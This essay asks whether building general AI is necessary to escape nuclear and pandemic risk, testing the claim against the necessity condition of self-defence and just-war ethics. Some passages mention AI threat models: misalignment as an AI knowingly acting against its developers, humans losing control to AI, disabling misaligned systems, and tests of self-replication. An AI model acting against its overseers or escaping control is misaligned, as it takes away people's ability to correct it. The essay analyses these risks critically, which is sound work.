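# Is risky AI necessary? Necessity and less risky alternatives as conditions on AI development

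## What is the argument that humanity needs advanced AI to escape other dangers?

Artificial intelligence that could do most human intellectual work and act on its own might cause a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Some of the people trying to build it say so. One defence of building it anyway is that humanity is already in danger. A nuclear war could start in any year, somebody could engineer a pandemic, and a sufficiently capable AI might protect people from both. On this view, that protection could justify the risk of building it.

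Whether the defence works depends partly on how large the various dangers are, and just as much on whether something safer would do the same job. The people who make the argument have said much less about the second question.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Toby Ord, interviewed by Fitch, gave two examples of losses that would leave people alive: a collapse so complete that the survivors remain foragers forever, and a worldwide totalitarian regime that nobody can escape. For a single person, the equivalents would be death and life imprisonment, not the loss of a job or a house.

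Baseline risk is the existential risk humanity would face from everything other than AI. For a household considering a wood stove, the baseline is the chance that the house would burn down without one, from old wiring or a forgotten candle.

Dangers also differ in how they depend on time. A state risk builds up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, whereas people run a transition risk once, when they move from one situation to another. Suppose a family lives under a dead tree. The tree might fall on the roof any winter, so leaving it there is a state risk. Felling it is a transition risk, because the trunk may fall the wrong way that afternoon, but after that the danger is over. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, gives asteroids as an example of a state risk, since an impact by 2030 is more likely than an impact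 by 2029, and AI as perhaps the clearest transition risk. There is always some reason to end a state risk soon, but there is no general presumption for or against postponing a transition.

General AI, also called AGI, is highly capable AI that can work across most domains and act on its own. Asked to organise a conference, it would choose the venue, write to the speakers and replace a caterer who cancels, without anybody directing each step. Authors set different thresholds for "highly capable". In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

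Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost all intellectual work, including biology, strategy and persuasion. Tool AI is kept narrow, non-autonomous or limited in capability so that people stay in control of it. For example, a satellite navigation system works out the route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Tool AI need not be weak. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that a superintelligence restricted to certain problems might be feasible, but that a general one would make its own plans and so be better thought of as an agent than as a tool.

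### The argument in steps

In its barest form the argument runs like this:

1. Humanity faces standing dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which together make up a serious baseline risk.
2. General AI, if it worked as intended, would greatly reduce those dangers.
3. General AI would bring an existential risk of its own, but a smaller one than the risk it would remove.
4. So the risk of building general AI is worth taking.

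The opening claim is widely held. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) write in *Existential Risk and Growth* that one prominent view in their field is that humanity is living through a "time of perils", which will end in either stability or ruin. The conclusion also depends on the claim that AI is the smaller danger, but this claim often goes unstated.

Shah and colleagues distinguish four ways general AI could cause severe harm. People may use the system to do damage (misuse), or the system may knowingly act against its developers' intentions (misalignment). It may also cause harm without knowing that it will (mistakes), or many people and systems may together produce an outcome that no single one of them could have prevented (structural risks). Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Ord worries that humans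 could lose control to AI. Humans' mental abilities let them decide what happens to chimpanzees, and an AI that outperformed people at almost every task might leave people in the chimpanzees' position.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne base the threat on two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either is false. Scientific barriers might prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If such systems are built anyway, their goals might be compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals are not. Each of these possibilities faces its own difficulties, and they argue that ruling out a significant risk would require unreasonable confidence in them.

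### Who makes it, and in what form

Bostrom's 2003 paper contains an early version of the argument, based on the order in which technologies arrive. He reasoned that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take that risk in any case. A superintelligence that came first might remove the danger of advanced nanotechnology being used in war or terrorism. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive both. As an invented example, if each technology had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity, and a successful superintelligence removed the danger from nanotechnology entirely, the total risk would be 10 per cent with superintelligence first and 19 per cent with nanotechnology first. Bostrom concluded in favour of "implementing superintelligence, with great care, as soon as possible".

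The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence will arrive anyway, which makes every alternative seem only to delay it. The second is that the risk of building it does not fall while people wait.

In *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, Arturo Macias (2023) starts with nuclear weapons. He argues that a financial crash or an ecological crisis would not end civilisation by itself, but would raise the chance of war, and a war can turn nuclear. In the discussion below the essay, he grants that even a full nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia would not kill everybody. He still counts nuclear war as an existential risk because he thinks the survivors would live in militarised or totalitarian societies that would go on fighting.

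Macias sees two ways out. The slow one is "organic stabilization", in which wealth comes to depend more on skills and technology than on land, so conquest becomes less profitable, and trade and personal ties bind the ruling classes of different countries together. This seemed to him to be working from 1991 to the mid-2010s. Then Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with personal rule, Russia went to war in Ukraine, and North Korea built up its arsenal. Macias considers the slow route too fragile to rely on, though not useless. The second way is to build a superhuman intelligence, which he argues could design better political settlements than people can, predict their results better, and have no national or factional interest of its own. Safety researchers worry that such an AI might have interests that conflict with human ones.

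His evidence that AI is the smaller danger is that we see no sign of alien civilisations. If they tended to destroy themselves in nuclear wars, the galaxy would look empty, as it does, whereas if their own AIs tended to kill them, those AIs would still be around and visibly spreading. This is weak evidence, because AIs that spread at close to the speed of light would give almost no warning of their approach, so a galaxy filling up with them could look just as empty from Earth.

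Macias ends by arguing that anyone who wants to ban general AI should offer another way to escape these dangers. This is a reasonable demand, and he partly meets it himself. He lists dispersed manufacturing and small nuclear power plants, which would leave an enemy fewer decisive targets, as well as cheap rockets for missile defence and synthetic food for a nuclear winter. He adds that AI could speed up all of these even if nobody ever builds general AI. But he wants them developed alongside general AI, and does not consider how much danger would remain if people had only these technologies.

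The argument also has supporters among AI industry leaders. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was on its way. "I think we need the cavalry today," he said. His examples were climate change and disease, which are not the usual examples of extinction risks, and he named misuse and loss of control as dangers of AI itself. As for alternatives to AI, he does not expect countries to act together quickly enough on climate to achieve anything meaningful. A defender of AI could extend this political prediction to arms control or biodefence, but would have to show that it holds there too.

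In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returned to an argument he first made more than twenty years earlier. He argues that an aligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals fit human interests, could advise on the likely results of world-scale decisions, help coordinate efforts to avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. He thinks developing AI is more like a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease than like Russian roulette. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it a small daily risk of death adds up. Similarly, forgoing superintelligence means accepting 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, plus an existential risk that he expects to grow.

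The surgery comparison fits the structure of the choice well, but that doesn't mean the paper shows AI to be humanity's best protection from extinction. Bostrom's calculations concern the life expectancy of people now alive, and most of the gain comes from ending ageing and disease. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to an online forum, he warned that he had set aside the analysis aimed at minimising existential risk. Häggström reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

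A more ambitious version of the argument comes from longtermism, the view that the far future matters enormously and that people today can affect it. In this version, the disaster is never building advanced AI. Humanity might forgo it out of fear and live much as it does now for another 100,000 years, until a supervolcano or an asteroid wipes it out. If that future held only a billionth of the value that was possible, the loss would be nearly as great as from extinction this century. Such stagnation would count as an existential catastrophe, because the term includes a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

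Even if all of that is true, it is an argument only against giving up advanced AI permanently. A disaster 100,000 years away is no reason to hurry, unless a pause is likely to become a permanent ban. It is also doubtful that technical progress must now stop unless autonomous machines take over the work. The last two centuries of rapid progress happened without advanced AI, so the claim needs support.

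### Better than what?

All these versions establish, at most, that general AI is better than some particular alternative. The alternative matters a great deal, and there are three that the argument tends to run together:

- General AI against nothing: is humanity safer with it than if it simply goes on living with the present dangers?
- General AI against other means: is humanity safer with it than with arms control, biodefence, tool AI and whatever else might reduce the same dangers?
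- General AI now against general AI later: is humanity safer if people build it soon than if they first spend years making it less dangerous?

Bostrom's heart patient faces all three questions. Surgery may well be better than doing nothing, but a competent doctor would also discuss drugs and stents, and would mention it if a better surgeon were due next year. Bostrom's 2026 paper considers doing nothing and discusses waiting at length, but it covers little about the equivalent of drugs and stents.

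In the ethics of self-defence, a harmful act must meet two separate conditions to be justified. The proportionality condition requires that the act prevent enough harm to justify the harm it does, compared with doing nothing. The necessity condition requires that every less harmful option protect so much less that the extra harm is worth it. Suppose a man is about to be murdered. On most views, killing the attacker is proportionate. But if the man could be just as safe by shutting a door, killing is unnecessary and therefore wrong. The four-step argument, if sound, shows that building general AI meets something like the proportionality condition, but not that it meets the necessity condition. The less harmful options include a delayed, safer version of the same AI as well as alternatives such as a vaccine.

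Some invented numbers show how the argument depends on the alternatives to building AI now. Suppose that the baseline risk is 20 per cent over a century, and that general AI built today would have a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity but would otherwise remove every other danger. Humanity's chance of surviving the century is then 80 per cent with no action and 90 per cent with AI, so the argument succeeds if these are the only options. But if arms control and biodefence could cut the baseline risk to 5 per cent without general AI, survival would rise to 95 per cent and AI would no longer be the safest choice. Or suppose that ten years of research would halve the danger of the AI itself. Waiting would expose humanity to about 2 per cent of baseline risk, but the chance of survival would be near 93 per cent, which is still better than building today. If arms control and biodefence could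 only reduce the baseline risk to 15 per cent, survival would be 85 per cent, and building AI today would be safer than relying on them.

A defender of AI can make the good reply that a century is too short a period to consider. State risks accumulate, so a 5 per cent risk per century comes to about 40 per cent over a thousand years, while humanity runs the transition risk of AI only once. But this is a reason to build general AI at some point in the next thousand years, and does little to support building it now.

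Delaying general AI and reducing other dangers without it also support each other. Lowering the baseline risk makes each year of waiting less dangerous, which leaves more time to make general AI safe. Bostrom accepts a similar argument about ageing. He writes that it might make sense to wait fifty years before launching AGI if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without it. He allows that such a breakthrough could come from specialised AI or ordinary medicine.

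## When is harm necessary in the ethics of self-defence and war?

A man who can shut a door instead of killing his attacker has an easy choice, because shutting it protects him just as well and hurts nobody. Most choices are harder, because the gentler option may be less reliable, it may hurt a different person, or the defender may not know about it.

Philosophers generally agree on four conditions for justified self-defence. The threat must be unjustified, there must be some reason to put the defender's interests ahead of the attacker's, and the harm to the attacker must be both proportionate and necessary. The usual reason for favouring the defender is that the attacker is liable to harm, meaning that she has lost her right against it, normally through her own conduct. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, Lazar (2012) observed that philosophers had written a great deal about the other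 three conditions but had mostly neglected necessity. He started from the ordinary meaning of "necessity" and revised it whenever it gave the wrong answer in a particular case.

### Who suffers the harm, and what the defender knows

In the ordinary sense, harm is necessary if the defender could not avert the threat by doing less harm to the attacker. If he can save his life either by killing her or by breaking her leg, he must break her leg.

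This leaves out harm to people other than the attacker. Suppose a defender can stop his attacker by shooting her in the arm or the leg. Either shot would injure her equally, but one aimed at the leg might also hit a bystander. Aiming at the leg is clearly unnecessary, although it does the attacker no extra harm. The risk to the bystander bears on necessity as well as proportionality. If the defender were saving nine other people as well as himself, some risk to a bystander might well be proportionate, but it would still be unnecessary because shooting her in the arm would stop her.

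Counting harm to everybody equally doesn't work either. If the shot to the leg did slightly less harm in total, the defender would have to choose it on an equal count, even though it would shift part of the injury onto a bystander. Lazar therefore compares morally weighted harm, in which harm to a bystander counts for more than the same harm to an attacker. McMahan (2016) gives a starker example in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*. Soldiers can save ten innocent people either by killing the two men who are culpably trying to murder them, or by disabling the men harmlessly in a way that unavoidably kills one bystander. Choosing the second option would clearly be wrong, even though it causes fewer deaths. The law of armed conflict goes further than either philosopher. When commanders choose between targets of similar military value, an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions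 requires them to pick the one that endangers civilians least, without counting harm to enemy soldiers.

Lazar then turns to what the defender knows, with three cases:

- A man shoots his attacker dead. A hidden button under his desk would have raised an impenetrable barrier between them, but he did not know about it and nobody could have expected him to.
- A man shoots his attacker in the leg to spare her life. The bullet cuts an artery and she bleeds to death. By a fluke, a shot to the head would have lodged in her skull and left her alive.
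- A man could kill his attacker with one clean shot, but he throws a grenade at her while a bystander is standing next to her. By luck, both women survive.

The two killings were unnecessary and the grenade was necessary if we judge by all the facts. The evidence-relative standard, which is based on what a reasonable person could have known at the time, gives the opposite verdict in all three cases. Lazar uses this standard, partly because it fits what most people think about such cases.

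Lazar also argues that under the other standard, lethal self-defence would almost never be justified, because in almost every real case some shot at some angle would have disabled the attacker without killing her. He does not accept pacifism, so he rejects the standard, though a pacifist could welcome this result. The defender may even know that a non-lethal shot exists, but that doesn't help him because he does not know which shot it is.

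### Options with different chances of success

So far, the definition assumes that the gentler option works. Suppose instead that the defender has a 0.9 chance of surviving if he shoots the attacker dead, and a 0.5 chance if he tries to disarm her, which would break one of her ribs. Disarming her could avert the threat and risks less harm, so the definition as it stands requires him to disarm her. It would require this even if disarming her had a 0.1 chance of success, which would give his own life almost no weight.

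Lazar tries several repairs. One is to consider only options whose chance of success is high enough, but any threshold looks arbitrary. A better one is to allow the defender the best chance he can get without doing disproportionate harm, and then require him to use the least harmful way of getting that chance. He may then shoot an attacker to save his own life, since killing for that reason is usually proportionate.

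But now suppose that disarming her has a 0.85 chance of success. Shooting still gives him the best chance, so the repaired definition lets him kill her instead of breaking her rib, for an extra 0.05 chance of success. An attacker's life counts for less than her victim's, but surely not for that little. The problem is worse if the attacker would grab a bystander as a human shield as soon as the defender raised his gun. It seems that the defender should then accept some extra risk to himself to spare the bystander, but the repaired definition would let him shoot for any gain in safety, however small, so long as the shooting was proportionate.

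The same objection applies if the gentler option need only offer a "similar" chance, because there will be a pair of options just on either side of the line where similarity ends.

Lazar concludes that no threshold will work, and that the defender has to compare the options two at a time. Roughly, his final rule is that a harm is necessary if a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge that, compared with every less harmful option, the extra protection justifies the extra risk of harm. This is the right comparison to make, but someone still has to judge whether an extra 0.4 chance of survival, or even an extra 0.05, is worth a life.

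### Working the numbers

Lazar sums up each option in two numbers, the morally weighted risk of harm it inflicts and the morally weighted risk of harm it averts. If the defender would break his own arm while disarming the attacker, that injury reduces the second number. The weighting already accounts for who suffers the harm, so a unit of harm inflicted counts the same as a unit averted. A more harmful option meets the necessity condition only if the extra weighted harm it inflicts is no greater than the extra weighted harm it averts.

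The first two rows below are Lazar's. The other two are invented.

| Gentler option | Harsher option | Extra harm inflicted | Extra harm averted | Does the harsher option pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [10, 10] | [11, 10] | 1 | 0 | No |
| [10, 10] | [15, 14] | 5 | 4 | No |
| [10, 20] | [15, 24] | 5 | 4 | No |
| [10, 20] | [15, 26] | 5 | 6 | Yes |

Option [11, 10] inflicts one more unit of harm than [10, 10] and averts no more, so it is unnecessary even in the ordinary sense of the word. Lazar's rule goes further and also excludes [15, 14] when [10, 10] is available. The harsher option is more effective, but it inflicts five more units of harm to avert only four more.

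His second pair is not an ideal illustration, because [15, 14] does more harm than it prevents and would fail even if the only alternative were to do nothing. The pair [10, 20] and [15, 24] is clearer. Both options are much better than doing nothing, but the more harmful one still fails because its five extra units of harm prevent only four more.

### Why more than one option can pass

Suppose the defender can shoot the attacker, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her by breaking her arm, or do nothing. Shooting gives him the best chance of survival, and beheading and disarming give him equal, lower chances. Shooting passes Lazar's test if the better chance of survival justifies killing her. Disarming also passes, because it harms her more than doing nothing would but may save his life. Beheading fails, because it does far more harm than disarming and is no more likely to save him. If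 disarming were impossible, beheading would pass, because no less harmful option would offer comparable protection. So an act can become unnecessary just because a new alternative becomes available.

The defender may therefore choose between shooting and disarming. If he is reluctant to kill, he may take the gentler and riskier course.

Other philosophers leave less room for choice. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka (2008) subtracts the relevant harms of each option from its relevant benefits, and permits war only if its net result is better than that of every alternative. McMahan requires defenders to choose the morally best of the proportionate options, setting aside any burden on themselves. Suppose that disarming an attacker inflicts 5 units of harm and averts 15, while shooting inflicts 10 and averts 22. Both options pass Lazar's test, because shooting inflicts five more units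 than disarming but averts seven more. Only shooting passes Hurka's test, because its net result is 12 and that of disarming is 10.

Which rule is better seems to depend on whose safety is at stake. A man defending himself can reasonably risk his own life to spare his attacker's, but a bodyguard who takes the same chance is risking his client's life. McMahan's examples are about soldiers protecting civilians, where the stricter rule is more plausible.

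McMahan reaches his rule by rejecting two common ones. The first forbids a harmful act whenever a less harmful means exists. But suppose soldiers can either save 100 civilians for certain, killing one bystander as a side effect, or kill no bystander and have only an 80 per cent chance of saving the 100. He thinks the more harmful option doesn't cause unnecessary harm, because its chance of success is much better.

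The other common rule compares an act only with alternatives that are at least as likely to succeed. McMahan imagines soldiers who can either kill ten unjust combatants, with a 99 per cent chance of saving 100 civilians, or save the civilians for certain while killing two bystanders and no combatants. The certain option passes because no alternative is as likely to succeed. McMahan finds this perverse, because the extra percentage point saves, on average, one more civilian, while the certain option kills two people who are not liable to any harm. Lazar's rule would give the same answer in both cases, as long as the combatants' deaths count for much less than the bystanders'.

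### How necessity relates to proportionality

Whether an act of defence is proportionate depends only on how it compares with doing nothing. To decide whether the act is necessary, McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* compares it with other kinds of defence and also with negotiation and retreat.

Proportionate harm can obviously be unnecessary, as when using the door would be enough. It is less obvious whether necessary harm can be disproportionate. Suppose a woman is about to pinch somebody viciously, and the only way to stop her is to kill her. McMahan describes the killing as necessary but disproportionate, and says that the victim must put up with the pinch. Hurka similarly thinks that a war can be the only way to achieve certain goods and still do too much harm. On Lazar's definition, the killing is unnecessary, because doing nothing is one of the options and avoiding a pinch does not justify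 the extra harm of killing her.

Nobody in this dispute thinks the killing is permissible. The disagreement is about whether the necessity test should count doing nothing as an alternative. If it should, any harm that passes the necessity test also passes the proportionality test, which compares the harm only with doing nothing.

A necessary harm can be disproportionate when doing no harm is impossible. In Lazar's pressure-pad case, an attacker is about to break the defender's wrist, and the defender's foot is on a pad. If he keeps it there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, a different dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot passes the necessity test, because the only other option is worse for the attacker and protects the defender's wrist no better. But a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist, because proportionality is judged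 against a baseline of no harm even when the defender has no harmless option.

Suppose there is also a third dart. If the defender presses harder on the pad, the attacker will get only a bad headache, and the defender will have a good chance of saving his wrist. If the headache is proportionate, hospitalising the attacker is no longer necessary, because raising a good chance of saving a wrist to a certainty cannot justify a year in hospital instead of a headache. In general, if one option inflicts more weighted harm than it averts, and a gentler one does not, the harsher option's extra harm must exceed its extra protection. So necessity implies proportionality whenever a proportionate option exists, and doing nothing, where possible, is always proportionate.

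In the original pressure-pad case, the defender should still lift his foot. Lazar calls this the lesser evil, the least bad thing to do when every available act is wrong, rather than justified self-defence.

McMahan uses the term "lesser-evil justification" more specifically, for a defence of harming people who are not liable on the ground that this prevents much greater harm to others. A liable person may sometimes suffer more harm than she would have caused. For example, it can be proportionate to kill somebody to stop her torturing an innocent person, even if death is worse than the torture. But when the people harmed are bystanders, the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm done. In one of McMahan's examples, he stipulates that soldiers may kill one bystander as a side effect only if they save at least five people. Lazar likewise thinks that harm to people who are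 not liable could pass his test, but only if it were very slight and the harm averted very serious.

### Which alternatives count

An alternative normally makes a harm unnecessary only if it serves the same end. Hurka points out that the United States could have spent the money for the 1991 Gulf War on aid to Africa instead, and might have done more good. In his view this doesn't show that the war was unnecessary, since aid to Africa would not have gotten Iraq out of Kuwait.

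McMahan agrees about necessity, but he doesn't think this makes the war permissible. He imagines a state that can either fight a humanitarian war that saves 10,000 people or use the same resources to eradicate a disease and save 100,000. The war might be necessary and proportionate and still be wrong to fight.

In *Killing and Rescuing*, Kieran Oberman proposes changing the necessity condition. He argues that killing can be unnecessary because of an alternative that rescues the same people from a different threat, or even different people from a different threat. He notes that there are plenty of opportunities to rescue people peacefully from poverty and disease, so his view would have radical consequences.

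Even without Oberman's revision, whether a war is necessary depends heavily on how one describes its aim. Before the Gulf War, some governments wanted to negotiate an Iraqi withdrawal, which would probably have meant concessions over disputed islands. If the aim was only to free Kuwait, negotiation was a serious alternative to war. The United States and its closest allies also wanted to deter future aggressors, and a deal that rewarded Iraq would not have done that. Hurka accepts deterrence as a relevant benefit once a country has a just cause for war, but not as a sufficient reason to start one. He doesn't count every benefit, however. Ending a recession through military spending, for example, cannot make a war necessary. Without some such limit, a government could rule out any alternative to war by adding more aims.

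### War as a last resort

Traditional just war theory has two necessity conditions. Soldiers must not do unnecessary harm in battle, and a government may go to war only as a last resort. Hurka treats last resort as the necessity condition for the decision to go to war. Many critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq appealed to this condition when they argued that UN inspections could have eliminated any weapons of mass destruction just as well.

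The usual version of the last-resort condition requires governments to have tried, for a reasonable time and without success, any peaceful options that had a reasonable chance of working. Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, wants to drop the condition because following it can mean causing or allowing severe harm. For example, a government may let a massacre continue while it tries each peaceful option in turn. This is a good objection if last resort means trying the alternatives in sequence before war, but a weaker one if it means comparing war with the alternatives, because the comparison includes the harm caused by waiting. In Hurka's example, diplomacy fails after giving an aggressor time to rearm, and the eventual war is bloodier.

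Philosophers also disagree about whether last resort should be a condition of its own. In *Just Cause and 'Right Intention'*, Steinhoff (2014) argues that last resort is just one part of proportionality, because whether a war is proportionate already depends on what other means are available and how likely they are to work.

Uniacke (2023), in *In Defence of Necessity*, replies with an example. Children are suffering from heat exhaustion in a locked car, and a rescuer has only a screwdriver and somebody else's valuable antique war club. To decide whether she needs the club, she asks whether the screwdriver would break the toughened glass in time. To decide whether using the club is proportionate, she weighs damage to the club and the car against the children's plight. If there is also a brick that would work just as well, using the club is still proportionate, but it is unnecessary. Steinhoff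 might answer that damaging the club is disproportionate compared with using the brick. Uniacke thinks this answer changes the comparison, because it weighs the damage against the option of using the brick instead of against the children's plight.

She also cites an English case from 1884, *Dudley and Stephens*. After a shipwreck, two sailors killed the cabin boy for food. The jury accepted that the men would otherwise have died before rescue came, but the court rejected the argument that killing him was the lesser evil.

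Uniacke is right that necessity and proportionality involve different comparisons. A war that is better than doing nothing may be worse than sanctions, and a government that uses one word for both comparisons can easily make only the one that favours war. She is less convincing when she says that necessity is mainly a matter of prediction and proportionality a matter of value. Two people can agree that disarming an attacker has a 0.85 chance of success and shooting her a 0.9 chance, and still disagree about whether the difference justifies killing her. Steinhoff accepts in *Reply to Critics* (2023) that the two conditions are separate in individual self-defence, and argues for merging them only in the theory of war.

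If his single test compares war with every alternative, including doing nothing, it should permit the same wars as two separate tests. The choice between them then depends on which is more useful to people who make or criticise decisions. Pattison (2023), in *In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria*, thinks that all the traditional conditions for going to war reduce to proportionality in principle, but that we should keep last resort as a separate condition in practice. Leaders can too easily claim that their war is proportionate. A last resort condition lets critics make more specific objections, such as that the United States and Britain should have given the weapons inspector Hans Blix more time in Iraq.

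War also makes the test harder to pass. Someone attacked in the street can be fairly sure that the threat is real and unjustified, and that stopping the attacker will end it. Soldiers can be sure of much less. The threat to their country may be exaggerated, their targets may not be liable, and killing any one enemy soldier probably contributes little to victory. Lazar argues that these doubts give less weight to the benefit of averting the threat, which may not be genuine, and more weight to the harm done to the targets, who may be innocent. He thinks a test as strict as the one for individual self-defence would forbid nearly all killing in war, so he concludes that the test for war must be more permissive. One could equally conclude that fewer wars are justified than people suppose.

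### When several people could act

All of this assumes a single defender with a fixed list of options. Lazar also imagines three people, each facing a different attacker. Each can survive alone only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anybody. No defender can choose the joint plan alone, since it works only if the others join in, so each may be justified as an individual in killing. But Lazar thinks that if the three are acting as a group, the group acts wrongly by inflicting three avoidable deaths, and its members have a duty to coordinate. He regards armies as the clearest example of such groups.

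Linda Eggert (2024) goes further in *Necessity and Other-Defence*, arguing that one person's options can limit how much harm another may inflict, even if the two do not form a group. Suppose one person could stop an attack by inflicting five units of harm, and another could stop it by inflicting three. If each person must consider only her own options, the first may inflict five. Eggert thinks that only three units are necessary, whoever inflicts them.

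She illustrates this with a careful driver whose car, through a freak accident, is about to kill a pedestrian. The pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade. But a third person can and will stop the car with spike strips, which would only injure the driver. Eggert concludes that the pedestrian must not throw the grenade. She argues that defensive harm is meant to stop a threat, not to punish anybody, so it shouldn't matter who stops it.

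Whether a person's defensive harm is necessary therefore depends on what others are likely to do, not only on what they could do. If the pedestrian cannot know that the rescuer will act, he may throw the grenade on the evidence he has, even if she would in fact have saved him. Eggert doesn't say how likely rescue must be before he has to rely on it, but suggests that this depends on how bad the threat is and how much harm the defence would do. If a runaway trolley will kill a man unless he diverts it, which would break a bystander's leg, he need not wait for a rescuer who will probably arrive in time. If the trolley will only break his legs, and diverting it would break the bystander's foot, he may have to wait, because he would eventually recover and could be compensated.

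People also cannot simply take one another's behaviour as given. Eggert thinks that if the victim can get the rescuer to act without taking on an unreasonable burden, the victim may have to do so. She applies this to last resort. Suppose country A could stop a rogue state only by a military intervention that would kill many innocent people, while country B could stop it by diplomatic pressure. If A could persuade B to apply the pressure, A's intervention may be unnecessary, even though it is A's only effective option by itself. The case for intervening is stronger if B would probably refuse whatever A said, but A would need good evidence of that, and asking B is usually the best way to get it.

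## Can a test made for self-defence be applied to building AI?

The necessity condition in self-defence ethics carries over to AI fairly well, even though the companies that build general AI are not under attack and the people they endanger have not attacked anyone. The parts of self-defence ethics that do not carry over are mostly the ones that make it easier to justify harming people.

### Matching the parts

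Self-defence and the case for general AI line up roughly like this:

| | A man defending himself | Building general AI to protect humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | One attacker, now | Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers, over decades |
| Defender | The man | An AI company or a government |
| People protected | The man | Everybody |
| People put at risk | Mainly the attacker | Everybody |
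| Options | Shoot, disarm, retreat, do nothing | General AI now or later, tool AI, arms control, biodefence, do nothing |

The requirement of a threat is the part of the self-defence test that fits AI development least well. Self-defence is justified only against an unjustified threat. A terrorist engineering a virus poses one, but a virus that jumps from bats to people wrongs nobody, and neither does old age. However, people may also do damage to escape natural dangers. Uniacke's rescuer wants to break a car window because of the heat, and we still expect her to use the brick rather than the antique club.

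The available alternatives also depend on who the defender is. A government can choose arms control, but an AI company can only build general AI, build something else or stop. If only the company's own options count, it has few alternatives to compare. But on Eggert's view, the company's method is unnecessary if somebody else can and will reduce the same dangers at less risk. A company that says it is protecting humanity should probably compare its plan with everything humanity could do to reduce those dangers.

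Applying the test also requires deciding what counts as one act. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against judging each new model separately. If a 2 per cent chance of destroying the world were acceptable for one model, it would also be acceptable for the next one and for every competitor's model. After 35 such releases, humanity would more likely than not be extinct. So the test has to cover the whole programme of building general AI.

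### People who have attacked nobody

The people endangered by AI are not morally liable to be harmed, so the usual reason for favouring the defender does not apply. As Lazar notes in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, some philosophers think a defender may put his own interests first anyway. This wouldn't help an AI company much, because it claims to be protecting other people, and a permission to favour one's own life surely does not extend to endangering eight billion others.

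A lesser-evil justification fits better, and it is normally stricter. Suppose general AI would remove 15 percentage points of existential risk and add 10 of its own, for a net reduction of 5 points. At the five-to-one ratio that McMahan stipulated for his soldiers, the 10 added points would count as 50, far more than the 15 removed, so general AI would fail the test. To pass, it could add at most 3 points. There is no agreed ratio for AI, but any ratio well above one makes a large difference.

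The people endangered by AI may not be bystanders, since most of them are also the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose a dam is about to fail above a town. An engineer can relieve the pressure by blasting a channel, with a small chance of bringing the whole dam down at once. If everybody lives on the valley floor, the blast improves each person's chance of survival, so he is not sacrificing some people for others. If we treat the danger to the townspeople as a loss of protection, as Lazar treats a defender's own broken arm, we compare 15 with 10, and the riskier option passes.

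A family might also live on a hill beside the dam, where the blast could reach them but the flood could not. They are ordinary bystanders, so the engineer needs a stronger justification for endangering them.

Some people are in a similar position with AI. Someone in New Zealand is much more likely to survive a nuclear war between NATO and Russia than someone in Warsaw, but both would die if an AI killed everyone. Building general AI therefore looks partly like a dangerous rescue and partly like endangering some people to rescue others. The right weight for the risk is probably somewhere between the weights for those two cases.

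### Risk instead of certain harm

A defender who shoots knows that he will probably hurt somebody, whereas an AI company may hurt nobody. This difference matters less than it seems, because Lazar's test already compares risks. People also impose risks on each other every day without asking, for example by driving to work. Häggström would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of a fatal crash, since crossing a street is far more dangerous.

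AI risk differs from the risk of driving because nobody has reliable odds for an AI catastrophe, and one failure could kill everybody. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström takes this figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because philosophers still dispute how to reason about tiny chances of enormous losses.

Häggström compares AI with the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Some people on the Manhattan Project feared that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Three physicists who investigated thought this very unlikely, but still wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable". The project went ahead anyway. Häggström sees a similarity in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, but that more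 research was needed.

The atmosphere did not catch fire, and physicists now know that it could not have. By the evidence-relative standard, this doesn't settle whether the Trinity test was justified, just as the two women's survival did not justify throwing Lazar's grenade. The answer depends on how much doubt remained in 1945 and what would have been lost by spending another few months on calculation.

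### Wealth and other benefits

AI companies have aims besides preventing wars and pandemics. They want to sell useful products, and they hope that AI will speed up medical progress and make the world much richer.

Most side benefits don't help justify force in self-defence. A man who could stop his attacker by shutting the door may not shoot her instead because he would also inherit her house. Hurka likewise doesn't count ending a recession as a reason for war. By that standard, if vaccines and arms control would protect people about as well as general AI, any wealth it would bring cannot make it necessary for protection.

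A defender of AI could reply that societies routinely accept deaths for the sake of convenience. Governments could prevent most road deaths by making everybody drive at walking pace, but hardly anyone wants that. If shorter journeys can justify some deaths, then presumably the great wealth AI might create can justify some risk.

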